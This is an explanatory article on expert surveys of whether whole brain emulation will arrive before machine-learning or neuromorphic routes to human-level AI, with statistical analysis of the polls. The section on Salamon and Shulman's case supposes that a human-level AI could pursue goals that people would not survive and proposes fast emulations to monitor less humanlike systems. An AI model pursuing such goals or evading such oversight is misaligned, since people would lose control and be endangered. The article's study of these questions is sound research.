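# Expert surveys on whether brain emulation will come before other routes to human-level AI

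## Brain emulation, machine learning and the question of which comes first

Whole brain emulation (emulation, for short) would be a computer model of a particular brain, made from scans of it and detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The technology does not exist yet. A working emulation of a person would be one form of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do, and creating it would not require anyone to design or train an artificial mind. Most AI developers instead train systems on data. Since 2011, several groups have asked experts or forecasters, directly or indirectly, which approach will produce human-level AI first. Their headline figures for emulation range from 0% to 46%, partly because their questions differed.

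### Scanning, interpreting and running a brain

The standard account of how emulation would work is *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of an expert workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Much of it lists what engineers would have to learn to do in order to scan a brain, translate the scan into a software model, and run the model.

In the version the workshop participants thought most likely, scanning would destroy the brain. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the participants settled on a resolution of roughly 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Neuroscientists already prepared small pieces of tissue this way, but a whole brain is far larger, and the process could tolerate much less damage.

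In the interpretation stage, software turns the images into an inventory of the brain's parts. It corrects distortions, fills gaps, traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another) and sorts the cells into types. It must then use still images of dead tissue to estimate how each cell and synapse behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom left open how much of that behaviour an electron microscope can reveal.

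Running the model takes equations for how each part changes over time, a simulated or robotic body, and a very large computer, whose size depends on the level of detail. In an informal poll, workshop participants put the necessary level somewhere between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell, though two hoped a coarser model would be enough and two suspected that early emulations would need protein-level detail. The spiking network would need 10^18 operations per second and the model with cell chemistry 10^25. A model between the two, which covers the electrical behaviour of cells in detail, would need 10^22. Sandberg and Bostrom calculated that a million dollars would first buy that much processing power between 2033 and 2068, depending on which hardware trend is extrapolated, and concluded that human emulation should be possible before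 mid-century if this level of detail is enough. These dates are based on computing trends and don't predict when a usable scan will be available.

Brain emulation assumes scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour can be reproduced without modelling its smallest parts. A programmer can imitate an old computer without modelling the electrons in its chips, because the computer's logic does not depend on what each electron does. Turbulent fluids have no such cut-off, and small disturbances in them spread upward to the largest scale. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, emulation will fail.

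"Emulation" also has a stricter meaning than "simulation", since an emulation must reproduce a system's internal process as well as its behaviour. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t. Inputs I move it to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's within some tolerance, given a matching initial state and the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy would track the original for long, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise.

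Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent an answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. They also revise the three capabilities needed for emulation to recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation and embodiment. They list recording from living brains separately because a wiring diagram alone leaves too many of the model's parameters undetermined.

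Even a true emulation might fall short of human-level AI. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success, a "functional" emulation need only produce recognisable brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. An "individual" emulation behaves like a particular person and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Doing all the tasks of an ordinary human job is a further level. Survey respondents who see only the word "emulation" may have any of these in mind.

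### The other routes

In machine learning, developers don't copy a brain but write a learning procedure, supply data or experience, and let training find the settings that produce competent behaviour. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were developed this way. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of a bird's feathers and muscles. Older texts use the wider term de novo AI, meaning AI that people design from scratch, which also includes programs that people write by hand or derive from mathematical principles.

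Neuromorphic AI lies between de novo AI and emulation. Its builders borrow mechanisms from the brain without reproducing any individual brain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom described it as AI with "elements cribbed from biology" and without full biological realism. According to Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, neuromorphic AI requires more conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation requires more knowledge of the details. Eth places a simulated generic human brain, which copies nobody in particular, somewhere between the two. This complicates counting survey responses, because two respondents who both expected the first human-level AI to be a generic brain of that kind might disagree about whether to call it emulation.

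### Why the order looked open around 2010

The case for emulation as a serious contender goes back at least to Hanson (1994), *If Uploads Come First* ("upload" is an older word for an emulated person). Hanson, an economist, compared emulation to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding what the software does. De novo AI is more like writing a new version from scratch. If computers match the power of a human brain before anyone knows how to write a human-level mind, neuroscientists could still copy a working one, provided they can model small units of the brain well enough and record how the units connect. The argument depends on AI being very hard to design, which Hanson offered as a supposition, and on small units being possible to model before anyone understands the whole brain.

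Sandberg and Bostrom described emulation as an engineering project with a well-defined goal and a list of subtasks, some of which the computer industry was already funding. For AI they saw no "clear metric" of the distance to success. Nobody around 2010 knew what building AI from scratch required, so nobody could show that it would arrive before emulation, whose steps could at least be listed. As late as 2014, The Conversation published Bostrom's view that several paths should get there eventually and that "we don't know which of them will get there first."

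A weakness in this reasoning is that a measurable distance can still be long. The roadmap showed that emulation was far off, for reasons people could list. People knew too little about AI to say whether it was far off or close, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves named it as a technology that might overtake emulation.

They granted that emulation is not purely a matter of engineering, since it needs some functional understanding, at least to recognise which data matter and to test whether a model works. They also expected extra money to do less to fill gaps in neuroscience than to relieve shortages of microscopes or processors. When Sandberg (2014) tried to date the separate parts in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, interpreting the scans was the hardest to estimate. It is difficult to compare this problem with earlier research projects because nobody can tell which ones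 it resembles until much of the work is done.

Progress on either route can also help the other. Human-level AI would remove some of the reasons to build emulations, but it could bring emulation closer by speeding up neuroscience. Researchers who learned how cortical circuits process information and learn could also use that knowledge in AI. In 2014, Bostrom thought that work on emulation would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. If so, emulation research could contribute a lot to human-level AI even if emulation doesn't come first.

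People cared about which came first because they expected the consequences to differ. Hanson foresaw an economy of emulated workers, so cheap to copy that wages would fall to nearly the lowest that any of them would accept. Others were concerned with safety, because an emulated person would already have human values, while the makers of AI built from scratch would have to find a way to add them. In 2011, workshop participants debated whether to speed up emulation research.

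### Three kinds of question

Surveys have approached the subject with questions of three kinds.

- A first-arrival question is about which of several routes will reach a stated goal first. An example is Metaculus' *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, on a website where users post probabilities and earn points for accuracy: "Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?"
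- A timeline question is about the year by which something will exist, at one or more levels of probability. In the survey *What are memories made of?*, neuroscientists gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that somebody would have emulated a human brain, with "Never" as a possible answer.
- A contribution question is about which research approaches will help most, and respondents may choose several. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a question of this kind to experts, with emulation among the approaches on offer.

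Only a question about which route will arrive first gives a probability that emulation comes first. People who expect another route to arrive first can still give answers to the other two kinds of question that look very favourable to emulation.

A hypothetical neuroscientist might imagine 100 equally likely futures. In 85 of them, machine learning leads to human-level AI before 2050, ahead of any emulation. In the other 15, machine learning has stalled by then. Emulation gets there first in 5 of these, some other route does in 4, and nobody ever builds human-level AI in the remaining 6. She also believes that a human emulation will exist by 2070 in 50 of the 100 futures. Since emulation comes first in only 5, another kind of human-level AI must precede it in at least 45 of those 50, and may have helped with the neuroscience.

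She gives 2070 as her even-odds date on a timeline question. On a question about what will contribute to human-level AI, she ticks emulation because she expects AI developers to learn from the work on cortical circuits. When asked whether emulation will arrive first, she gives it a 5% chance. These answers are consistent, but a reader who saw only the second would take her for an enthusiast.

Real forecasts show a similar pattern. In October 2025, the page for Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) showed an estimate of November 2073 from 173 forecasters. It also showed a 1% chance, from 434 forecasters, that emulation would be the first route to human-level AI. The overlap between the two groups is unknown, so the figures do not show what any single forecaster believes, but one person could hold both views.

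### First, or first if any route succeeds

The neuroscientist's 5% is a share of all 100 futures, including the 6 in which every route fails. It is her unconditional probability that emulation comes first. Without those 6 she has 5 futures out of 94, or 5.3%, and this is her conditional probability: the chance that emulation comes first, given that some route succeeds. In general,

P(emulation first, given some success) = P(emulation first) / (1 − P(no route ever succeeds)).

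The correction barely changes her estimate. A more sceptical colleague might think that every route fails in 60 futures out of 100, emulation comes first in 10, and something else comes first in 30. From the same beliefs, his probability that emulation comes first is 10% unconditionally and 25% if some route succeeds.

A survey needs to make clear how it treats the possibility that neither route ever leads to human-level AI. If the question is unconditional, that outcome counts against emulation, and respondents need a separate option for it or an instruction to treat it as a "no". If the question is conditional on one of the routes succeeding, that outcome is excluded, and the wording has to say so. A survey that offers only the two routes will probably get a mixture of both interpretations, with some people answering 10% and others 25% even though they agree on the underlying probabilities.

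Timelines can also be conditional on emulation arriving at all. Sandberg's 2014 model generated 100,000 scenarios and gave an even chance of emulation before 2064, "if it ever arrives". In 20% of the scenarios hardware never became good enough, so the unconditional chance by 2064 was about 40%. An alternative run with an older set of computing data gave an earlier even-odds date of 2059, but 51% of its scenarios failed, so the unconditional chance by then was only about 25%. Sandberg warned against treating the failure rates as serious estimates. They also exclude the possibility that scan interpretation has no solution, because the model assumes it has one.

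An edit to Metaculus's first-arrival question on 20 October 2018 changed the forecast from one kind of probability to the other. The question originally resolved as "no" if neither an emulation nor another human-level AI had appeared before 2060. It now resolves as "ambiguous" in that case, so forecasters estimate the chance that emulation comes first, given that some route succeeds before 2060. If the invented neuroscientist places all 5 of her emulation-first futures after 2060, her correct answer on Metaculus is 0%, even though she still believes emulation has a 5% chance of coming first.

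## The 2011 Oxford conference poll

On Sunday 16 January 2011, people at an Oxford conference on the future of machine intelligence filled in a paper form with eight questions. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms and, in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), put the response rate at about 41%, so roughly 85 people could have answered. They defined a human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

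The conference had a speaker for almost every approach. The programme of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that ran the event, lists talks by a Google researcher on simple statistical models and by Demis Hassabis, then a neuroscientist at University College London, on combining neuroscience with machine learning. Randal Koene of Carboncopies, a group that promotes emulation, spoke on "substrate independent minds". Sandberg and Bostrom do not say when people filled in the form that day, so respondents may not yet have heard all the talks.

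The question about emulation was Question 5, "How similar will the first human-level machine intelligence be to the human brain?" Of the 35 respondents, 32 answered it, circling whichever of three options they thought most likely.

| Option on the form | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely close to biology (whole brain emulation / 'uploading')" | 8 | 25% |
| "Substantially inspired by biology" | 12 | 37.5% |
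| "Completely artificial (human brains and artificial brains are related as birds are to planes)" | 12 | 37.5% |

This is close to asking which route will arrive first, but the options describe degrees of resemblance to a brain, which is not quite the same thing. A simulated generic brain could reasonably count as "extremely close to biology". Machine learning also has no option of its own. Artificial neural networks took their basic idea from neurons but learn from data in ways that may be quite unlike a brain, so one respondent could have put them under "substantially inspired" and another under "completely artificial". The 24 votes that didn't go to emulation therefore can't all be counted as votes for machine learning.

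Respondents also had to assume that a human-level machine would eventually be built, with no deadline. Some doubted this in their answers to a separate timeline question. Two implied that human-level machine intelligence would never arrive, and three put its eventual probability between 50% and 90%. The group's median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of its arrival were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

### Why 25% is not a probability

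A quarter of the 32 people who answered thought emulation was the most likely option. This doesn't mean that the group saw a 25% chance of emulation coming first. If everyone had given emulation a 30% chance and each of the two alternatives 35%, emulation would have received no votes. A small shift in those estimates, to 34% for emulation and 33% for each alternative, would have given it all 32.

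The votes do put some limits on what the respondents believed. Anyone who circles the likeliest of three options must give it at least a third of the probability, and can give neither of the others more than a half. So the 8 people who chose emulation gave it somewhere between 33% and 100%, and the 24 who chose something else gave it between 0% and 50%. The group's average probability must then lie between

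(8 × 1/3 + 24 × 0) / 32 = 8%

and

(8 × 1 + 24 × 1/2) / 32 = 62.5%.

The published answers do not narrow this range. Sandberg and Bostrom used a better format elsewhere on the same form. When they asked what type of organisation would first develop human-level machine intelligence, they told respondents to assume that it was possible and to give a probability for each type. The same instruction in question 5 would have produced the figure that readers now try to infer from the votes.

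### How much 32 votes can show

Even if the 32 respondents were a random sample from a larger population of similar people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of that population who would choose emulation would run from about 13% to 42% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples).

Sandberg and Bostrom reported that the three-way result was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The usual test compares the observed votes, O, with the votes expected under an even split, E, which here is 32/3 or 10.67 for each option:

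χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = (8 − 10.67)²/10.67 + 2 × (12 − 10.67)²/10.67 = 1.0

With two degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.6. If the three options were equally popular, about 60% of samples this size would be at least this uneven.

That is weak evidence that opinion really was evenly divided, because a test on 32 votes detects only very large differences. It would have rejected an even split at the usual 5% level only if emulation had received at most 4 votes or at least 18, with the other options sharing the rest equally. Random circling would also tend to produce an even split, and people's judgements often drift towards one whatever the options are.

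The respondents were not a random sample, and their answers may not have been independent. Sandberg and Bostrom mention visiting groups "with presumably correlated views" but give no figures for the correlation. As a hypothetical example, if everyone had come in groups of four, and answers within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the 32 answers would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 10% to 49%.

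The result also depends on how the options are grouped. *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3, 2011), Sandberg's blog post about the poll that April, describes participants as "fairly evenly distributed" between biologically inspired and completely artificial AI. This counts emulation as biologically inspired, which gives that side 20 votes against 12. The post does not mention that emulation was the least popular of the three options.

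### Emulated mice, dogs and monkeys

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents to name any milestone that would make them expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. They printed 24 free-text replies, including two from people who declined to name one. Eight replies mentioned emulation or uploading, usually of an animal: a "simple mammal", a mouse, a dog, a monkey (twice), a primate. One of the respondents who named a monkey added the condition that no legal regulation stood in the way.

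For these respondents, the hard part of emulation was getting any complex brain to work. Five years is a short time to go from emulating a monkey to emulating a human, whose brain is many times larger, and it makes sense only if the remaining work is mostly more scanning and computing. That fits the 2008 roadmap's description of emulation as an engineering project. It also explains why one respondent wanted the emulated monkey to show "cognitive performance like monkey", since without such a check a large simulation might have all the right parts and still not think.

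But someone can expect human-level AI to follow a milestone without thinking the milestone is likely. A respondent could consistently believe that an emulated monkey would bring human-level AI within five years, doubt that anyone will emulate a monkey this century, and circle "completely artificial". Most of the eight also named another sign. The person who wrote "Full dog emulation" listed artificial computer scientists that develop useful new algorithms, and another respondent would have accepted either an uploaded mammal or AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones.

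Many of the other replies also mentioned animals or children, including rat-level and ape-level intelligence, crow-level AI built from scientific theory and explicitly not by emulation, a toddler, and a child of seven or eight. Many in the group seem to have pictured machine intelligence advancing through the levels of animal minds, with people only a little above monkeys. Emulating an animal would fit that picture even for those who expect AI to arrive some other way, because everyone would recognise it as a step. A few replies had nothing to do with brains or animals, such as winning an Oxford Union-style debate, or an AI creating the world's best chess program.

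### Who answered

Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from fields including neuroscience, psychology, physics, literature and business. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant differences between fields in the type of AI people expected, even after merging the groups into two larger ones.

But with groups this small, only a very large disagreement would have been detectable. If three of the six philosophers (50%) and one of the eight AI researchers (12.5%) had chosen emulation, the gap could still easily have arisen by chance (p is about 0.24 on Fisher's exact test). The safer conclusion is that the poll was too small to show whether AI researchers and philosophers disagreed about emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom also looked for correlations between answers, and none of the three that survived their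 correction for multiple comparisons involved the type of AI. So there is no sign that people who favoured emulation expected human-level AI sooner or later than others did.

The survey asked how likely IBM's computer Watson was to beat human champions at the quiz show Jeopardy. Respondents gave a median probability of 64.5%, and Watson won a few weeks later, in February. This is mildly to their credit, but a single game is very little evidence of how well they judge events decades away.

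The more serious worry is that a conference about AI and its effects on the world attracts people who expect those effects soon. AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on when human-level AI might arrive, argues in its *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* that attendees therefore probably expect human-level AI earlier than equally expert people elsewhere. Its *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) adds that people who work towards general AI are likely to be optimistic about it, partly because optimists are more likely to choose such work.

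The choice of respondents probably affected the result for emulation too. The institute that ran the conference had published the standard roadmap for emulation less than three years before, and most respondents said they researched the conference's subject or had a significant interest in it. They had thought about emulation more than the average AI researcher had, and may have been more likely to choose it. AI Impacts considers that the 41% response rate limits bias from people who didn't reply, but this seems too optimistic, since about 50 people returned no form and their views could have moved the 25% figure a long way in either direction.

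Sandberg and Bostrom called the poll "an informal polling of an already self-selected group" and advised considerable caution in interpreting it. They listed the small number of replies and the simple questionnaire among its faults. The blog post concludes more bluntly that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular".

### Two earlier polls

In July 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark fifty years since the summer project that launched AI as a field. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and printed three questions from the opening day. Two are about understanding the brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. In the table, "within 50 years" combines the responses for all the shorter periods offered.

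| Earliest date for | Votes | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the brain's basic operations ("mental steps") well enough | 89 | 49% | 29% | 21% |
| Understanding the brain's architecture well enough | 110 | 46% | 40% | 14% |
| Machines that simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 19% | 41% | 41% |

Nearly half the voters expected enough understanding of the brain by 2056, but fewer than one in five expected the machines by then. Some may have thought that building them would take decades after the science was done. The wording may also have made voters more doubtful. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser suggested that some respondents may have taken "every aspect" of intelligence to include consciousness. He also suggested that many respondents were probably students, not experts.

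The brain questions are about when the brain will be understood, so they are not an early measure of support for emulation. Someone who answered "never" could still agree with Hanson that a brain can be copied without being understood, and someone who expected that understanding within 25 years might expect AI developers to use it in neuromorphic designs long before anybody scanned a whole brain.

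The other poll took place in March 2009 at AGI-09, a conference in Washington for people who work on artificial general intelligence. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*) questioned 21 participants, 17 of whom said they were actively doing AI research. In the academic version of the study, *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report that a majority favoured an integrative approach over one centred on a particular technique. Probability theory had the most support among the narrower techniques, though not much.

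According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the options for the software behind the first general AIs were seven single techniques, including neural networks, learning by simulated evolution and a large store of hand-entered knowledge, and an integrative design that combines several techniques. Emulation was not an option, so respondents who expected it to come first could not say so. The survey also asked whether emulations would be conscious and whether it would be best to "emulate the human brain as closely as possible". Goertzel and colleagues give no result for the second question in their summary, and it concerns the best approach, which may not be the one that succeeds first.

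Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted the strong preference for integrative designs in 2009 with their own flat result, and noted that the earlier survey had listed more methods. The different options could explain the whole contrast. Anyone who doubted that a single technique would be enough could easily choose "integrative design" in 2009, but in 2011 they would have had to decide how brain-like the combination would be. The two polls also cannot count as separate samples of expert opinion, because Müller and Bostrom report a "significant overlap" between the participants.

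## The 2011 workshop on whether to speed up brain emulation

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used to hold a conference on advanced AI called the Singularity Summit. Workshop participants gave their views on emulation at the 2009 and 2011 summits. They were interested in whether emulation would come before other routes to human-level AI because they thought people might be able to change the order, and they wanted to know whether anyone should try.

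The 2009 programme on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page lists a talk by Sandberg on the roadmap for emulation. According to the magazine Reason, Sandberg told the audience that humanity would end up with uploaded people unless AI arrived first. In an informal poll at the workshop that year, the "vast majority" of participants thought emulation would be a safer way into advanced AI. Salamon reported this result in 2011 in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, without giving counts. The poll measured which route participants preferred, and they may have expected a different one to come first.

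### The case for emulation first

Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute, developed the argument with Carl Shulman, a visiting fellow there. They started from the premise that any human-level AI would be dangerous. Its owners could copy it onto every available computer and run it faster as hardware improved, and it could work on improving itself. They argued that most goals it might pursue would lead it to change the world in ways people would not survive.

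An emulation would at least begin with human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon called emulations a "relatively known quantity" but illustrated the downside with a picture of marching soldiers. Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so institutions could choose whom to emulate and design rules for the emulations before the technology existed.

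Running emulated researchers faster than people would give them more time for safety work. Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. If the leading project in an AI race had a similar lead, reached emulation first, and ran its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of working time. This would require a lot of spare hardware. The 2008 roadmap's middle estimate is that one emulation at normal speed needs 10^22 operations per second, so one running a thousand times faster would need 10^25, and a research team would need many times that. The leader would also have to stop rivals from stealing a copy.

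Emulations would also be easier to test than people. An operator could repeatedly start an emulated person from the same saved state, see how that person behaved in different situations, and assign only reliable versions to sensitive jobs. Salamon acknowledged that moral objections might rule this out.

These advantages matter mainly because emulation would not remain the most advanced form of machine intelligence. If human researchers can design AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. Salamon and Shulman therefore saw emulation as a way to build later AI more safely. Fast emulations could closely monitor less humanlike systems. They would also have more thinking time for each unit of computing power, so they might rely on theory where human developers would use brute force.

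### Research that helps both routes

Even if emulation is safer, somebody would have to make it come first, and Salamon was least sure about this part of the argument. Emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, the field that would interpret the images. Salamon thought hardware progress was hard to influence. Imaging could be automated, and computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so extra money might do the most good there.

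But all of these also help people who want to build brain-like AI. Funding computational neuroscience is especially problematic, because developers of neuromorphic AI would use the same findings. Salamon asked whether the extra research would speed up brain emulation or neuromorphic AI more, and by how much, but concluded only that the plan was worth investigating.

*Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay from about the same time, disagreed about hardware. It argued that governments could delay emulation by regulating chip factories, which are few, expensive and easy for a state to control. The same regulation could slow other kinds of AI, so it's more useful for delaying human-level AI than for changing which route gets there first.

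### The workshop's answer

The 2011 workshop lasted two days and followed that year's summit in New York. The Oxford poll in January had asked what the first human-level machine intelligence would be like, and the workshop participants asked what would happen after each kind arrived.

They put the chance of a "win", meaning a good long-term outcome for humanity, at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first. This estimate doesn't show how likely they thought de novo AI was to come first. They thought neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation.

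The institute's short report on the workshop, published in 2012, gave the group's best guess as "humanity should not accelerate WBE-related tech" (WBE is whole brain emulation). The deciding argument was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) sooner, which seemed to lower the chance of a good outcome because there would be less time to prepare. The report called this a tiebreaker, which implies that the arguments about the order of arrival were roughly balanced. It also acknowledged "many shortcomings" in how the organisers had designed the exercise.

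### The decision as a calculation

The reasoning is easier to check with numbers. Let p be the chance that a route comes first and g the chance of a good outcome if it does, with D for de novo AI, N for neuromorphic AI and E for emulation. Then

P(good outcome) = p_D × g_D + p_N × g_N + p_E × g_E.

Suppose a big funding programme for emulation lowers de novo AI's chance of coming first by 10 percentage points. Some of those points go to emulation and the rest to neuromorphic AI. Only the 14% in the table comes from the workshop, and the other inputs are invented.

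| First to arrive | Good outcome if first | No programme | Half the points go to emulation | A fifth go to emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | 14% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 8% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| Emulation | 30% | 15% | 20% | 17% |
| Overall chance of a good outcome | | 14.3% | 14.8% | 14.1% |

The programme helps if half the points go to emulation and does harm if only a fifth do, even though emulation is more than twice as safe as de novo AI in both cases. If m is the total probability moved and s is the share of it that goes to emulation, the change in the chance of a good outcome is

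m × [s × g_E + (1 − s) × g_N − g_D].

With these inputs, the programme breaks even when s is (14 − 8) / (30 − 8), or about 27%. If neuromorphic AI had a 4% chance of going well instead of 8%, emulation would need 38% of the points. If neuromorphic AI were as safe as de novo AI, any positive share would be enough. So the result depends mostly on what share of the points goes to neuromorphic AI and how dangerous neuromorphic AI is.

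The original probabilities p do not appear in the second formula, so someone who gives emulation a 15% chance of coming first should make the same decision as someone who gives it 40%, if they agree about the programme's effects. Their forecasts still matter indirectly, because research can do little to change the order when one route is far ahead. Similarly, the workshop participants' belief that neuromorphic AI would probably come before emulation makes a large spillover plausible but doesn't establish its size.

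The gains are also small enough for timing to reverse them. In the better case, the programme raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 14.3% to 14.8%. That benefit would disappear if bringing machine intelligence forward made a good outcome about 3.4% less likely on every route, which would lower de novo AI's chance from 14% to 13.5%.

### Objections from early readers

In an online discussion soon after the report appeared, one reader asked whether the timing argument also counted against speeding up de novo AI. Those replying for the institute agreed that it did. They also accepted that some parts of emulation research might be worth accelerating, as they thought some topics in AI theory were. This narrows the workshop's advice considerably, because a funder could still look for projects that help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI.

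The same reader thought 14% was too optimistic. On that view, de novo AI is so hard to make safe that waiting for emulation looks better. In the calculation, lowering only g_D, from 14% to 5%, would make the programme worthwhile at any value of s, before counting the downsides of an earlier arrival. But if safe AI is harder to build than the workshop believed, g_E should fall too, because emulated researchers would eventually face the same problem.

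Another participant replied that emulation would speed up careless AI developers as much as careful ones, and so would leave their odds in the race about the same. The defence was that safe AI is much harder to build than unsafe AI, so a careful group needs a large advantage to win a direct race. In a race to emulation everyone is trying to build the same thing, so a narrow lead could be enough. The winners could then take their time over building AI, since they would already have most of what advanced AI could give them, though the critic doubted that people would be that sensible.

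There was also disagreement about whether neuromorphic AI would arrive first. One reader thought that knowing how neurons work would leave developers about as far from building a mind as knowing how transistors work. The reply was that evolution has already adapted neurons to produce intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them. Developers could also copy its simpler parts long before they could emulate the whole.

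### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom returned to the question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered three supposed advantages of developing emulation first: people would understand emulations better than AI, emulations would have human motives, and the change to a world with machine intelligence would be slower. He weighed these against the fact that humanity would then have to survive a second transition, to AI that is not a copy of anyone, as well as the first.

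That splits g_E into two parts, the chance of getting through the emulation period safely and the chance that the later arrival of AI then goes well. If the first is 70% (an invented figure), the second must exceed 20% for the emulation-first path to have better odds than the workshop's 14%. With the same 70%, if people without emulations already had a 60% chance of managing AI well, emulated researchers would have to raise it above 86%. This is why Bostrom thought that only those who are quite pessimistic about people's ability to manage AI without emulation should favor the emulation-first path.

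The emulation period would carry risks beyond those of ordinary human conflict. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, thought much would depend on computer security. Publishing the technology openly probably makes it safer if the machines that run emulations can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if they can't.

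Bostrom also regarded neuromorphic AI as the least safe route, so trying to reach emulation and producing neuromorphic AI instead could be worse than doing nothing. He concluded that promoting emulation makes most sense for someone who doubts that people can learn to control AI, worries little about the other dangers, expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default, and wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

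Whether faster progress is preferable depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom noted that people who care only about those already alive have a reason to want fast progress, because most of those people will otherwise die before they can benefit. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued in *Superintelligence 27 pathways and enablers*, however, that once such people have a reasonable chance of greatly extended lives, they have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should be less willing to accept risk for speed.

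### Whether emulation would arrive all at once

Grace also doubted that the change would be slower with emulation. Most technology improves step by step, but an emulation would take a finished design from nature. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, compares this to a locked store of advanced machines, where better lock-picking tools yield nothing until a lock opens and then yield a great many machines.

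Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it. Scientists who can nearly emulate a brain will probably understand parts of it well enough to improve other AI. This makes a sudden jump less likely. It also makes emulation less likely to come first, because scientists will already have used their partial knowledge in other AI. Christiano still thought a jump was possible if imaging and computing became good enough to run an emulation while neuroscience remained poor. Little knowledge would then spill over into other AI, so funding emulation is most likely to change which comes first under the same conditions that would make its arrival most abrupt.

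The question came up again when many people began to expect human-level AI sooner. Foresight Institute's *Foresight neurotech workshop 2023* (2023) listed three conditions for trying to achieve emulation first: AI must not be extremely close, a concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly, and the effort must not create other risks or ethical problems. The first two determine whether an effort could change which technology arrives first.

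*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a more recent essay, concentrates on the third. Its author thinks a finished emulation would be very valuable, but that a project which solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm by giving AI developers working pieces of the brain's machinery. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the scan would make this worse. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds, then become less like the human original as its artificial learning rules changed it. It would be a capable AI without the human values that were the reason for choosing emulation.

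A single secret project might avoid the spillover, but the author considers it implausible that one could reach emulation without leaks. The author allows that mapping the brain's wiring without working out how it learns may do less harm. A race to emulation could also make sense if some other group had already discovered the brain's important algorithms but hadn't yet turned them into a dangerous AI, because the emulation project would then have little new to leak.

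## The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012–2013

The polls and workshops of 2009 to 2011 drew on small groups of people attending meetings about advanced AI. Müller and Bostrom wanted to hear from a wider range of experts, and from November 2012 to May 2013 they invited about 550 people to fill in a short online form. In the first question, 29.0% of respondents ticked whole brain emulation, one of 17 options. None of the most-cited AI researchers ticked it, compared with 46% of those who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

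### Who received the form

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to do most people's jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. They coined the term because they thought existing ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", would associate the survey with particular groups or opinions.

| Group | Members | Asked in | Replies | Response rate |
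|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 | 49% |
| AGI | Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 | 65% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 | 10% |
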